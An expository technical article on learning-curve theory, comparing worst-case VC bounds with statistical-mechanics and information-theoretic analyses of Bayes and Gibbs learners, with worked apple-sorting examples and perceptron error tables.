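# Learning-curve bounds from statistical mechanics: how error falls with sample size in Bayesian and Gibbs learners

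## What is a learning curve, and what are Bayesian and Gibbs learners?

A learning curve shows how a learner's error on new cases depends on the number of examples it trained on. By the early 1990s, researchers had developed two different theories of such curves. Computer scientists proved bounds on the error that hold even for the worst-case problem. Physicists treated the learner as a system at thermal equilibrium, like a gas or a magnet, and calculated the error it typically makes. The two theories often give different shapes for the curve, and so different estimates of how much data is enough.

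In the theorists' sense, a learning curve plots error against the number of training examples, with the learner trained afresh for each set size. Neural-network engineers often use the term for a plot of error against the number of passes through a fixed set of data, which causes some confusion. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call this second plot a training curve. It is close to the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, to whom they trace the idea of a learning curve. In 1885 he recorded how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer lists of nonsense syllables.

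### Eleven rules for sorting apples

Suppose a packing machine grades apples by size from 1 to 10, with all grades equally common, and accepts an apple if its grade is above some cutoff. The cutoff is a whole number from 0 to 10, so there are eleven possible rules. A learner sees some apples and whether the machine accepted each one, and has to predict whether it will accept the next.

Suppose the true cutoff is 4. A learner that guesses 7 will mislabel grades 5, 6 and 7, so its generalisation error ε, the probability of a wrong label on a new example from the same source, is 30%. Its training error, the fraction of its training examples that it gets wrong, can be much lower. If the learner has seen only a rejected 3 and an accepted 8, a cutoff of 7 has a training error of zero, and so do cutoffs of 3, 4, 5 and 6. These five rules make up the version space, the set of rules that agree with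 every example so far.

A Bayesian learner also starts with a prior, which is a weight for each rule based on how plausible it is before any data arrive. Here all eleven rules start with the same weight, 1/11. Updating the weights after the two apples gives the posterior, in which the six refuted rules have weight zero and the five remaining rules have 1/5 each.

*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) studies two ways to make predictions from a posterior. The Bayes learner takes a vote of all the surviving rules, weighted by the posterior, and tosses a coin if the vote is tied. The Gibbs learner draws a single rule at random from the posterior and uses it to predict. For a new apple of grade 5, cutoffs 3 and 4 accept it, while 5, 6 and 7 reject it. The Bayes learner rejects the apple by three votes to two, which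 is the wrong prediction in this example, and the Gibbs learner accepts it with probability 2/5.

Across all ten grades, the Bayes learner's vote is equivalent to a cutoff of 5. When the true cutoff is 4, this vote is wrong about 10% of apples, and the Gibbs learner is wrong about 14% on average. Averaged over all five cutoffs that the two apples leave open, the error rates are 12% for Bayes and 16% for Gibbs. No learner can have a lower average error than the Bayes learner if the target comes from the prior.

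The Bayes learner's vote does not have to match any rule in the class, although in the apple problem it always matches one of the eleven. Suppose there are three rules, and each accepts a different one of three objects. The vote rejects all three objects, which none of the rules does. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire consider this a drawback of the Bayes learner, at least philosophically. The Gibbs learner doesn't have this drawback, because it always answers with a rule from the class.

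The learning curve gives the learner's average error over all the training sets of each size it might have drawn. If we also average over the true cutoff, the Gibbs learner's error on apples is 36% with no examples, 23% after one, 3.9% after ten and 1.2% after twenty. This second average is optional. Viering and Loog use "learning curve" for a single fixed problem and call a curve averaged over problems a "problem-average" curve. Bayesian analyses tend to use the problem average because the prior already supplies the weights.

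Everything so far assumes that some rule fits the data perfectly, which theorists call the realisable case. If some labels are wrong, the version space may be empty, so the physicists' Gibbs learner allows mistakes. It draws a rule with probability proportional to the prior weight times e^(−k/T), where k is the number of training mistakes and T is the temperature. At T = 1, each mistake cuts a rule's weight to 37% of what it was. At a very high temperature the data hardly matter. As T falls to zero, only the rules with the fewest mistakes keep any weight, so the learner again picks a random survivor, as in the apple problem. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* states that the analysis is valid for randomised training procedures that lead to this distribution over a network's weights.

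### The worst-case baseline

If the true rule belongs to a finite class F of |F| rules, a three-line derivation shows how much a learner can guarantee about its error without knowing how plausible each rule is or how common each grade of apple is.

1. A rule with generalisation error ε agrees with one random example with probability 1−ε, and so survives m independent examples with probability (1−ε)^m.
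2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). So the chance that any rule with error above ε survives is at most |F|(1−ε)^m, which is at most |F|e^(−εm).
3. Set that equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1−δ, every surviving rule has ε ≤ ln(|F|/δ)/m.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues call this the cardinality bound in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, because the number of rules is the only feature of the problem it depends on. It holds for any learner that picks a rule consistent with the data. If it takes N bits to specify a rule, then |F| = 2^N, and for large N the bound is about 0.69N/m, or 0.69/α, where α = m/N is the number of examples per bit.

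On the apples, with δ = 5%, the bound is correct and not very informative:

| Apples seen (m) | Gibbs learner's average error | Cardinality bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5% | above 100% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 54% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 27% |
| 40 | 0.14% | 13% |

The comparison is a little unfair, since the bound has to cover the worst survivor and the middle column is an average. But most of the gap is real. After forty apples the chance that any wrong cutoff survives at all is about 3%. The slack comes mainly from step 2, which charges for all eleven rules as if each had an error only just above ε, when most of them are far worse and disappear within a few examples. (Counting the rules separately at each level of error recovers much of what this throws away.)

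The cardinality bound is useless for an infinite class. If the cutoff can be any real number, for example, |F| is infinite and so is the bound. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the labellings a class can produce on a set of points. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. A cutoff can label one apple either way, but no cutoff accepts the smaller of two apples and rejects the larger, so d = 1 whether there are eleven cutoffs or infinitely many. The VC dimension is n + 1 for linear threshold functions in n dimensions, which split the space with a flat boundary, and 2n for boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

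Once m is well above d, the number of different labellings a class can produce on m points grows roughly like (m/d)^d, far more slowly than the 2^m possible labellings. So d ln(m/d) replaces ln|F| in the bound. In a realisable problem, where the class contains the target and the labels are noise-free, a single mistake is enough to eliminate a rule, and the worst-case error falls as d/m, up to logarithms. Otherwise, the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by something like √(d/m). The square root appears because an error rate measured on m examples fluctuates by about 1/√m from sampling noise, so it takes about 1/ε² examples to tell apart two imperfect rules whose errors differ by ε.

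Researchers took decades to settle where the logarithmic factors are needed, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In the realisable case, a learner that must answer with a rule from the class can need on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε examples to reach error ε. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) proved that a learner free to answer with a rule outside the class can reach the same error with d/ε examples, up to a constant and a term for the confidence level. In the general case, minimising the training error already achieves the best rate, d/ε², with no logarithm. No guarantee that holds for every source of data can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

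### Curves that did not fit

Real networks can learn from far fewer examples than d/m and √(d/m) imply. A network's VC dimension is roughly its number of weights, so by these formulas a network with a hundred thousand weights would need at least that many examples to perform well. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* (1989), Martin and Pittman trained networks on digits scanned from bank cheques. The largest had about 142,000 adjustable parameters. A worst-case estimate then in use implied that it would need roughly a million examples to reach 10% error, but about 5,000 were enough. A smaller network, with 18,560 parameters, generalised about as well as the largest.

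That result shows the bound is loose, but not whether its curve has the wrong shape or only the wrong constant. Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), ran a cleaner test. They trained networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units on two tasks. The first was to determine whether more than half of the inputs, each 0 or 1, were ones. The second was to determine whether the sum of the inputs, each a real number between 0 and 1, exceeded 25. Both tasks use the same class of networks, so worst-case theory gives them the same curve. The measured error fell exponentially in m with binary inputs, but as 1/m with real inputs, where it lay within a modest constant factor of the bound. A second pair of tasks, which needed hidden units, gave the same pattern, though the statistical evidence for an exponential was weaker.

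The apple example behaves the same way. With ten grades, each additional apple eventually multiplies the Gibbs learner's error by about 0.9. If the grades and the cutoff are real numbers instead, the average error after m apples is 2/(3(m+2)). After forty apples, this is 1.6%, compared with 0.14% for ten grades, even though the VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

The difference is that with ten grades every wrong cutoff has an error of at least 10%, so the learner can't get stuck on one that is almost right. In *Exhaustive Learning* (1990), the physicists Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues had shown that the learning curve depends only on how generalisation ability is distributed over the possible networks before training. A gap in that distribution next to perfect performance should give an exponential curve. It is unclear whether this explains the results for the binary networks, though, because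 Cohn and Tesauro reported exponential curves but no evidence of the gap in the journal version of their work, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992).

Another possible explanation is the training method. Backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error, does not search the whole class, and Vapnik conjectured that it reaches only a small part with a much smaller effective dimension. Using a different d might make the d/m form fit, but the bound would still fall as 1/m rather than exponentially.

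A worst-case bound can differ in shape from any real learning curve. A real curve belongs to one source of data, whereas the bound covers the worst source at each sample size m, and Viering and Loog point out that the worst source can change as m grows. Bousquet and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, held the source fixed and studied the realisable case, in which some rule in the class is perfect. They proved that the best achievable curve for any class then falls exponentially, as 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly. For learners that just minimise training error, Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found one more possible rate, log(m)/m. Hanneke (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, dropped the assumption of a perfect rule and found that exponential curves are still possible for some classes.

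These rates only hold eventually, however. Every finite class eventually has an exponential curve, a fact that *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) credits to earlier work, but a class of 2^N rules may not reach it until m is many times N. The physicists studied what happens while m is comparable with N, and their calculations produced curves with sudden drops in that range. Such drops also occur in practice. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), Yan, Mohr and Viering measured curves for 32 learning methods on up to 265 datasets and found that about 15% departed significantly from the expected pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. Some of these curves had abrupt improvements, which Yan and colleagues had not seen reported on real data before.

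### Three kinds of pessimism

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire trace the looseness of the VC bounds to three worst-case assumptions. The bounds cover the hardest target in the class, the hardest distribution of inputs, and every learner that fits the data, including one that always picks the worst rule in the version space. In the apple example, with a true cutoff of 4 and the same two apples seen, that worst rule is wrong 30% of the time, while a rule drawn at random from the version space is wrong 14% of the time.

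Haussler and colleagues relax each assumption. They draw the target from a prior instead of letting an adversary choose it. Their bounds depend on the inputs the learner actually receives, or on the known distribution of those inputs. They analyze the Bayes and Gibbs learners in particular and bound their errors by the information each new label carries. Even when the prior and the input distribution are arbitrary, the average error is at most d/m for the Bayes learner and 2d/m for the Gibbs learner, with no logarithmic factor. A sharper bound requires knowing something about the prior or the inputs, and in practice a learner's prior may well be wrong.

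## How does statistical mechanics calculate a learning curve?

The physicists got sharper curves by studying problems in which they knew both the prior and the inputs. In their standard model, the teacher–student setting, a known network (the teacher) labels random inputs, and a second network (the student) learns from the labelled examples. Both are usually perceptrons, which multiply each of their N inputs by a weight, add up the results, and output yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. The problem is called realisable if the student can take any weights the teacher might have.

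The methods came from work on spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random strengths. In a learning problem, the training set supplies the randomness. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, credits Elizabeth Gardner with opening up the field through her work on how much a network can store. Tishby, Levin and Solla derived the Gibbs distribution by requiring that minimising a network's error be equivalent to maximising its likelihood. Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, reached the same theory without statistical mechanics, so it doesn't depend on the physics. Györgyi and Tishby (1989), in *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule*, studied a perceptron that learns from a teacher's noisy examples.

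*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) compares three ways to calculate a learning curve. The high-temperature limit and the annealed approximation are short enough to do by hand. The replica method requires a much longer calculation but is meant to give the exact answer.

### From training mistakes to free energy

The Gibbs learner weights hypotheses by the formula that gives the probability of each state of a physical system at temperature T, with training mistakes in place of energy. If β stands for 1/T, a hypothesis with k training mistakes has probability

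prior × e^(−βk) / Z

The partition function Z is the sum of prior × e^(−βk) over all hypotheses (an integral if the weights are continuous). Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the apple problem, after a rejected 3 and an accepted 8, five of the eleven cutoffs have made no mistakes and the other six have made one each. At T = 1, Z is (5 + 6e^(−1))/11, or about 0.66, and the five perfect cutoffs together have 69% of the probability. As T falls to zero, Z falls to the share of the prior that the version space still holds, here 5/11.

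Physicists work with ln Z because differentiating it gives averages. For example, the derivative of −ln Z with respect to β is the learner's average number of training mistakes, which is 0.31 for the two apples at T = 1. The free energy is F = −T ln Z, so it carries the same information.

All of this applies to one dataset, but a learning curve should describe a typical one. Averaging Z over datasets gives a misleading answer. Suppose each new example leaves either 90% or 10% of the version space, with equal probability. After twenty examples, the average share left is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A typical run has ten examples of each kind and leaves 0.09^10, which is about 27,000 times smaller. Nearly all of the average comes from a few runs with unusually many 90% steps.

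Taking logarithms solves this problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many random terms stays close to its average. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, give this as the reason for averaging ln Z. The quantity to calculate is ⟨ln Z⟩, where ⟨…⟩ is an average over datasets, and e^⟨ln Z⟩ gives the typical size of Z. Physicists call ⟨ln Z⟩ a quenched average because the dataset stays fixed while the student's weights vary.

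### Why a large learner has a predictable error

The calculations use the thermodynamic limit, in which N and m grow without bound while their ratio α = m/N stays fixed. The hypotheses with generalisation error near ε have a prior volume of about e^(Ns(ε)), where s(ε) is the entropy. The data reduce the weight of these hypotheses by a factor that is also exponential in N, because m is proportional to N. Their total weight is therefore about e^(−Nf(ε)), where f(ε) is the penalty from the data minus the entropy.

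With N = 1,000, a difference of 0.01 in f changes the weight by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Nearly all the weight is therefore at the error that minimises f, and a student drawn at random from the posterior almost certainly has that error. Calculating a learning curve then means minimising a function of one or a few variables.

If N grew while the number of examples m stayed the same, the entropy would outweigh the data, and the student would do no better than it did before training. Seung and colleagues conclude that m should generally grow in proportion to N for the drop in error not to vanish as N goes to infinity.

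The dataset itself is a second source of fluctuation. Physicists generally assume that almost every dataset of the same size leads to the same error, a property they call self-averaging. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon tested this in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (1997) by training perceptrons with a method designed to match the Bayes learner's error. They used seven values of α from 1 to 14, at least seven network sizes N for each, and 500 to 20,000 training sets per setting. The variance of the error shrank in proportion to 1/N, and the fitted lines reached zero as N went to infinity.

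In the simulations, small networks made slightly fewer errors on average than the theory predicts for infinitely large ones. Buhot and colleagues attribute this to their inputs being strings of N binary digits, since αN examples cover a larger share of the 2^N possible inputs when N is small. But this difference shrinks as 1/N, while the spread between datasets shrinks only as 1/√N, so an individual network can easily do worse than predicted.

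### The perceptron at high temperature

A perceptron's generalisation error ε depends on the angle θ between the student's and teacher's weight vectors. The student and teacher each divide the input space with a flat boundary through the origin, and they classify an input differently when it falls between the two boundaries. If all input directions are equally likely, this happens with probability ε = θ/π. The overlap R, defined as the cosine of θ, is therefore cos(πε). When N is large, an untrained student's weight vector is almost exactly perpendicular to the teacher's, so R ≈ 0 and ε ≈ 50%.

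The entropy also comes from geometry. Only the direction of a weight vector affects its answers, so we can place all the students on a sphere. Those at angle θ from the teacher form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, and its volume is proportional to (sin θ)^(N−2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by N gives, for large N,

s(ε) = ln sin(πε)

This is zero at ε = 50% and falls without limit as ε approaches zero, because very few weight vectors lie close to the teacher.

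In the high-temperature limit, β goes to zero and α goes to infinity while their product βα stays fixed. Each mistake then barely reduces a student's weight, but there are a great many examples. Biehl summarizes this as "Almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples". The limit is useful because we can replace a student's number of training mistakes with its expected value, mε. The data then multiply the student's weight by e^(−βmε) = e^(−Nβαε).

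Chance makes some students look better on the training set than they are. Among roughly e^N distinguishable students, the luckiest makes on the order of √(mN) fewer mistakes than expected. Each mistake changes the exponent by β, so the total effect is about N√(β·βα). This becomes negligible compared with N as β goes to zero, and the approximation becomes exact in that limit.

The learning curve follows from minimising

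βαε − ln sin(πε)

Setting the derivative to zero gives βα = π cot(πε). The error ε is 40% at βα = 1, 18% at 5, 9.7% at 10 and 5.0% at 20. For small ε, cot(πε) ≈ 1/(πε), so ε ≈ 1/(βα).

So the error falls as the inverse of the number of examples because the entropy near perfect performance behaves like ln ε, whose slope is 1/ε. The student settles where that slope equals βα. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found the same 1/m decay whenever the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights. (A perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1 has a different entropy, and its error can drop suddenly to zero.)

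The formula is unreliable at low temperatures. If we hold α fixed and let β go to infinity, it gives zero error for a training set of any size, which is absurd.

### The annealed approximation

The annealed approximation works at any temperature. It replaces ⟨ln Z⟩ with ln⟨Z⟩, which is easy to calculate because the examples are independent. A student with error ε gets a random example right with probability 1−ε, which leaves its weight unchanged, and wrong with probability ε, which multiplies its weight by e^(−β). The average factor per example is 1 − (1−e^(−β))ε, and m examples raise this to the power m. The function to minimise is now

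−α ln[1 − (1−e^(−β))ε] − ln sin(πε)

When β is small, the first term becomes βαε, as before. At zero temperature it becomes −α ln(1−ε), which comes from the survival probability (1−ε)^m used to derive the cardinality bound. The minimum then satisfies α/(1−ε) = π cot(πε), and for large α the error is about 1/α. At T = 1 the same calculation gives about 1.58/α, so tolerating mistakes raises this student's error.

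The annealed approximation uses ln⟨Z⟩, which overstates the typical amount of the prior that survives, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm (Jensen's inequality). At zero temperature, it also weights each dataset's error in proportion to Z, the dataset's remaining version space. The datasets that rule out the least therefore count the most, and students that learn from them tend to have higher errors. As a result, the annealed curve for the perceptron is too pessimistic, though it has the right shape.

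### The replica method

The replica method aims at ⟨ln Z⟩ itself. It starts from the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (n→0) (⟨Z^n⟩ − 1)/n

which holds because Z^n = e^(n ln Z), and this is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is small. If n is a whole number, Z^n is the partition function of n separate students, or replicas, that all learn from the same dataset. Averaging it over datasets is much easier than averaging a logarithm. Lucibello and Malatesta divide the calculation into four steps.

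1. Write out Z^n for n students and average over the random inputs. The dataset disappears from the formula, but the students, which were independent for any given dataset, now depend on one another because they shared the same examples.
2. Describe this dependence by the overlaps, which are the only features of the weights that matter. There is one overlap for each pair of students, and one between each student and the teacher.
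3. Let N grow. The average becomes an integral over the overlaps of something exponential in N, so the largest term dominates, just as it did for a single student.
4. Guess that the students are interchangeable, so that every pair has the same overlap q and every student has the same overlap R with the teacher. The formula then contains n as an ordinary number, and n can go to zero.

The step to n = 0 has no general proof. The calculation gives ⟨Z^n⟩ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but many functions share the same values at those points. For example, adding a multiple of sin(πn) leaves these values unchanged but changes the slope at n = 0, which the identity uses. The calculation also takes N to infinity before taking n to zero, while the definition of the quenched average requires the opposite order.

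The guess in step 4, known as replica symmetry, can also be clearly wrong. Lucibello and Malatesta describe a perceptron with ±1 weights that has to memorise random labels. Under replica symmetry, solutions seem to exist up to 1.27 labels per weight, but N binary weights can't store more than N bits. The entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions, also becomes negative before that point, which is impossible if any solution exists. Giorgio Parisi's more elaborate scheme, replica symmetry breaking, allows the overlaps between students to differ.

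Proofs came later for many of the cases that matter here. For example, *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proved that the replica-symmetric formula gives the lowest achievable error for a class of models that includes the perceptron.

### The constants for the perceptron

For the continuous perceptron at zero temperature, the replica method gives an error of about 0.62/α for the Gibbs learner and 0.44/α for the Bayes learner. The table compares these learners with the annealed approximation at particular sample sizes. The annealed column comes from solving the condition in the previous section, and the Gibbs and Bayes columns come from numerically solving the replica equation that Buhot and colleagues give for R.

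| Examples per weight (α) | Gibbs learner, annealed | Gibbs learner, replica | Bayes learner, replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 34% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.2% |

The annealed approximation is almost exact with one example per weight (α = 1). It overestimates the Gibbs learner's error by half at α = 20 and by 60% when α is very large.

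The two replica constants differ by a factor of √2 because the two learners have different overlaps with the teacher. The teacher comes from the same prior as the students and agrees with all the data, so it is statistically equivalent to another random draw from the version space. A student's typical overlap with the teacher, R, therefore equals its typical overlap with another student, q. When N is large, the Bayes learner's vote is equivalent to a single perceptron whose weight vector is the average of all the students' vectors. If each student's vector has length 1, this average has length √q, because its squared length is the average overlap between pairs of students. When the average is rescaled to length 1, its overlap with the teacher is R/√q, or √R.

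When the error ε is small, R = cos(πε) is about 1 − (πε)²/2. Taking the square root of a number just below 1 roughly halves its distance from 1, so replacing R with √R roughly halves (πε)² and divides the error by about √2.

The vote keeps this advantage when some labels are wrong. Opper and Haussler, in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991), calculated the curves for a perceptron learning from noisy examples and found that the ratio again approaches √2 as α grows. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) applies these formulas to a perceptron with a teacher and finds that the vote has a lower error than a single student at every temperature and every α.

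A student can gain most of this advantage without taking a vote. Buhot and colleagues list an error of about 0.50/α for the perceptron that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, the idea behind support vector machines. They also found that the Bayes learner's average vector, which is the centre of mass of the version space, lies near the edge of that space. They suggest that the version space may be far from spherical.

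In *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues compare the constants with their own general bounds of d/m for Bayes and 2d/m for Gibbs. For these perceptrons d equals N, so the bounds are 1/α and 2/α. The Bayes learner's error is a little under half of its bound, and the Gibbs learner's is about a third of its bound. Unlike the bounds, the replica constants assume that the prior and the inputs are uniform over directions.

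### Where the shortcuts fail

Seung and colleagues checked the two simpler methods against the replica method on several perceptrons. When the rule was realisable, they found both to be "very good approximations". For the continuous perceptron, that description is fair for the shape of the curve but overstates the accuracy of the constant. Their earlier paper, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, also reports computer simulations of two perceptrons with discrete weights. The approximate results were numerically accurate at high temperatures, but only qualitatively correct at low ones.

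They then assumed that the approximations would work equally well for realisable problems in multilayer networks, which is a considerable extrapolation from single-layer perceptrons. They used this assumption to classify the possible shapes of a learning curve.

When no student can reproduce the rule, because the labels are noisy or the student's network is too simple, both approximations generally give the learning curve the wrong shape. Suppose the best available hypothesis mislabels 10% of new examples. At zero temperature, a hypothesis contributes to ⟨Z⟩ only through datasets on which it makes no mistakes. For the best hypothesis and 1,000 examples, the probability of such a dataset is 0.9^1000, or about 2 in 10^46. The annealed approximation therefore describes a learner whose data happen to make the rule look realisable, which real data would almost never do.

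In these problems, a hotter student isn't always worse, even though it gives less weight to its training errors. If some of the labels are wrong, a student at zero temperature adjusts its boundary to fit them, and a little thermal noise can help. Györgyi and Tishby had already examined this benefit. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* (1997) calculated it for a perceptron with a noisy teacher and found that the Gibbs learner did best at a temperature above zero when α was 2 or 5. This wasn't so when α was 1, since there is little reason to distrust any example when there are few. Seung and colleagues take the fact that error doesn't always rise with temperature as a sign that unrealisable rules need the full quenched average.

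Unrealisable rules can complicate the replica method. Seung and colleagues found that such rules can produce spin-glass phases, in which many regions of weight space have similarly low training error but are separated by high barriers. Two students that learn from the same data may end up in the same region or in different ones, so no single number q describes their overlap.

Assuming replica symmetry in such a case can change the learning curve's exponent as well as its constant. For noisy examples, Györgyi and Tishby's replica-symmetric solution gave an exponent that differed from a later result for a learner with a single parameter. Uezu and Kabashima (1996), in *Asymptotic behaviour in learning from stochastic examples*, repeated the calculation with one step of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking, and the results agreed.

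## How does the information in each label bound a Bayesian or Gibbs learner's error?

The replica method gives precise curves, but only for one kind of network at a time and only when N is large. Haussler and colleagues found bounds for the Bayes and Gibbs learners that hold for any class of rules, any prior and any sequence of inputs. They assume noiseless labels and, at first, that the target comes from the learner's prior. Their short proofs compare a learner's chance of a mistake on the next label with the amount of information in that label.

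### The volume ratio

After m examples, the version space holds a share V_m of the prior. The next label shrinks this share to V_(m+1). The volume ratio p = V_(m+1)/V_m is the posterior-weighted fraction of surviving rules that predict the next label correctly.

In the apple problem, suppose the true cutoff is 4 and the learner has seen a grade 3 apple rejected and a grade 8 apple accepted. The next apple is grade 5. Two of the five surviving cutoffs predict its label correctly, so p = 2/5.

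Both learners' errors and the information in the label depend only on p. The Gibbs learner is wrong with probability 1−p. The Bayes learner is wrong if p is below 1/2, right if p is above 1/2, and equally likely to be right or wrong if p is 1/2. The label carries −log₂ p bits of information, which is one bit if it halves the version space and zero if every surviving hypothesis predicted it. The grade 5 apple's label carries 1.32 bits.

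The next step is to average over targets. If the target comes from the prior, the posterior gives the correct odds for the next label. So when survivors with total weight p predict "accept", the machine accepts with probability p, and the volume ratio is then p. It rejects with probability 1−p, and the ratio is then 1−p. Weighting the two outcomes gives:

- expected information: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)
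- Bayes error: min(p, 1−p)
- Gibbs error: p(1−p) + (1−p)p = 2p(1−p)

H is the binary entropy function, which is at most one bit. For the grade 5 apple, the expected information is 0.97 bits, the Bayes error is 40% and the Gibbs error is 48%.

### The main inequality

For every p between 0 and 1,

min(p, 1−p) ≤ 2p(1−p) ≤ ½H(p)

The first step holds because 2p(1−p) is the smaller of p and 1−p multiplied by twice the larger, and twice the larger is at least 1. The second holds because the two sides are equal at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and the entropy curve lies above the parabola everywhere else.

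Suppose 90% of the posterior predicts one label. Then p = 0.9 and the label carries 0.469 bits on average. The Bayes error is 0.10 and the Gibbs error is 0.18, both below half the information, which is 0.234.

We can also work backwards from the information to the error. Let H⁻¹(q) be the number between 0 and 1/2 whose entropy is q, so that H⁻¹(0.469) = 0.10, which is exactly the Bayes error. When p varies from one case to another, the match is no longer exact. But H⁻¹ is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality it gives a lower bound. If I is the expected information in the next label, then

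H⁻¹(I) ≤ Bayes error ≤ Gibbs error ≤ ½I

Haussler and colleagues call this the main inequality in their 1991 companion paper with Manfred Opper. Tishby, Levin and Solla had already used the information gain as an upper bound on the error. The lower bound is a special case of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.

After the same two apples, the next apple's label carries 0.339 bits of information on average over all ten grades. The main inequality therefore puts both errors between 6.3% and 16.9%. The true values are 12% for Bayes and 16% for Gibbs. The lower bound is looser here because H⁻¹(I) is the error when the 0.339 bits are spread evenly over every grade, but six of the ten grades carry no information.

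The upper and lower bounds meet at I = 1, where both learners are guessing, and at I = 0, where neither makes mistakes. As I approaches 0, the difference between the bounds shrinks but their ratio grows like log(1/I), so the information determines the error up to a logarithmic factor. At I = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.09% and the upper bound is 0.5%.

The same formulas show that the Gibbs error is never more than twice the Bayes error, since 2p(1−p) ≤ 2 min(p, 1−p). The ratio is close to 2 when nearly all the surviving rules agree and close to 1 when they are evenly split. The perceptron's ratio of √2 is an average over many such cases. The bound does not hold for a learner that always uses the most probable rule. If one rule has 10% of the posterior and ninety others have 1% each, and all ninety disagree with it about the next label, that learner is wrong 90% of the time, compared with 18%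 for the Gibbs learner.

### Adding up the mistakes

The information in a single label can be hard to calculate, but the total over many labels is easy. Label k+1 carries log₂ V_k − log₂ V_(k+1) bits, so the sum over the first m labels telescopes to −log₂ V_m.

The average of this total over targets also has a simple meaning. Any m inputs sort the rules into groups, with two rules in the same group if they label all m inputs identically. The labels reveal which group contains the target and nothing more. The expected total information is therefore the entropy of this partition, H_m, and

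expected mistakes on the first m examples ≤ ½H_m

This applies to both learners, with the Gibbs learner drawing a fresh rule for each prediction.

Eleven equally likely cutoffs have an entropy of log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Each learner therefore makes at most half that number of mistakes on average, or 1.73, regardless of how many apples it sees or in what order, provided the order doesn't depend on the cutoff. With apples drawn at random, the Gibbs learner makes an average of 1.65 mistakes over an endless run and the Bayes learner makes 1.33.

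In a class of 2^N equally likely rules, the limit is N/2 mistakes, and a learner reaches it exactly on parity rules. Each parity rule outputs yes if an odd number of the inputs in a particular subset of N binary inputs are ones. A new label either eliminates exactly half of the remaining rules or carries no information, so the learner averages half a mistake per bit gained.

### From totals to a learning curve

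A bound on the total doesn't limit the error at any particular m, because the mistakes could come late. For a fixed sequence of inputs, the information can rise from one label to the next. The label of a grade 1 apple carries only 0.44 bits, since ten of the eleven cutoffs reject it, but if the next apple is grade 6, its label carries 0.91 bits on average.

Haussler and colleagues proved that this can't happen on average if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The partition that two inputs make jointly has at most the sum of the entropies of the partitions that each makes alone. So if the two inputs come in random order, the second adds, on average, no more information than the first. The same argument works for any two consecutive examples, starting from the version space that the earlier ones left.

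The gain from the mth label is therefore at most the average gain so far, H_m/m, where H_m is now also averaged over the inputs. The error on the mth example is then at most H_m/(2m). For a class of 2^N rules, this is at most N/(2m), or 0.5/α. The cardinality bound, which also holds for the worst surviving rule, is 0.69/α.

Like the cardinality bound, this one falls only as 1/m. On the 41st apple it allows an error of 4.2%, when the Gibbs learner's true error is 0.14%. The main inequality doesn't have this weakness, because the information in the 41st label is also tiny. This bound is looser because it replaces that information with the average over all 41 labels, and the first few labels contribute most of that average.

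For an infinite class we need some other way to limit H_m. The entropy of a partition is at most the logarithm of the number of groups, whatever the prior. Sauer's lemma, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved independently, limits the number of groups. If the VC dimension is d, then m inputs produce at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

groups, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from m. With d = 10 and m = 100, this is about 2^44 groups out of 2^100 conceivable labellings. Either learner therefore makes at most 22 mistakes on average in the first hundred examples. When m is much larger than d, the limit on the total is roughly (d/2) log₂(m/d).

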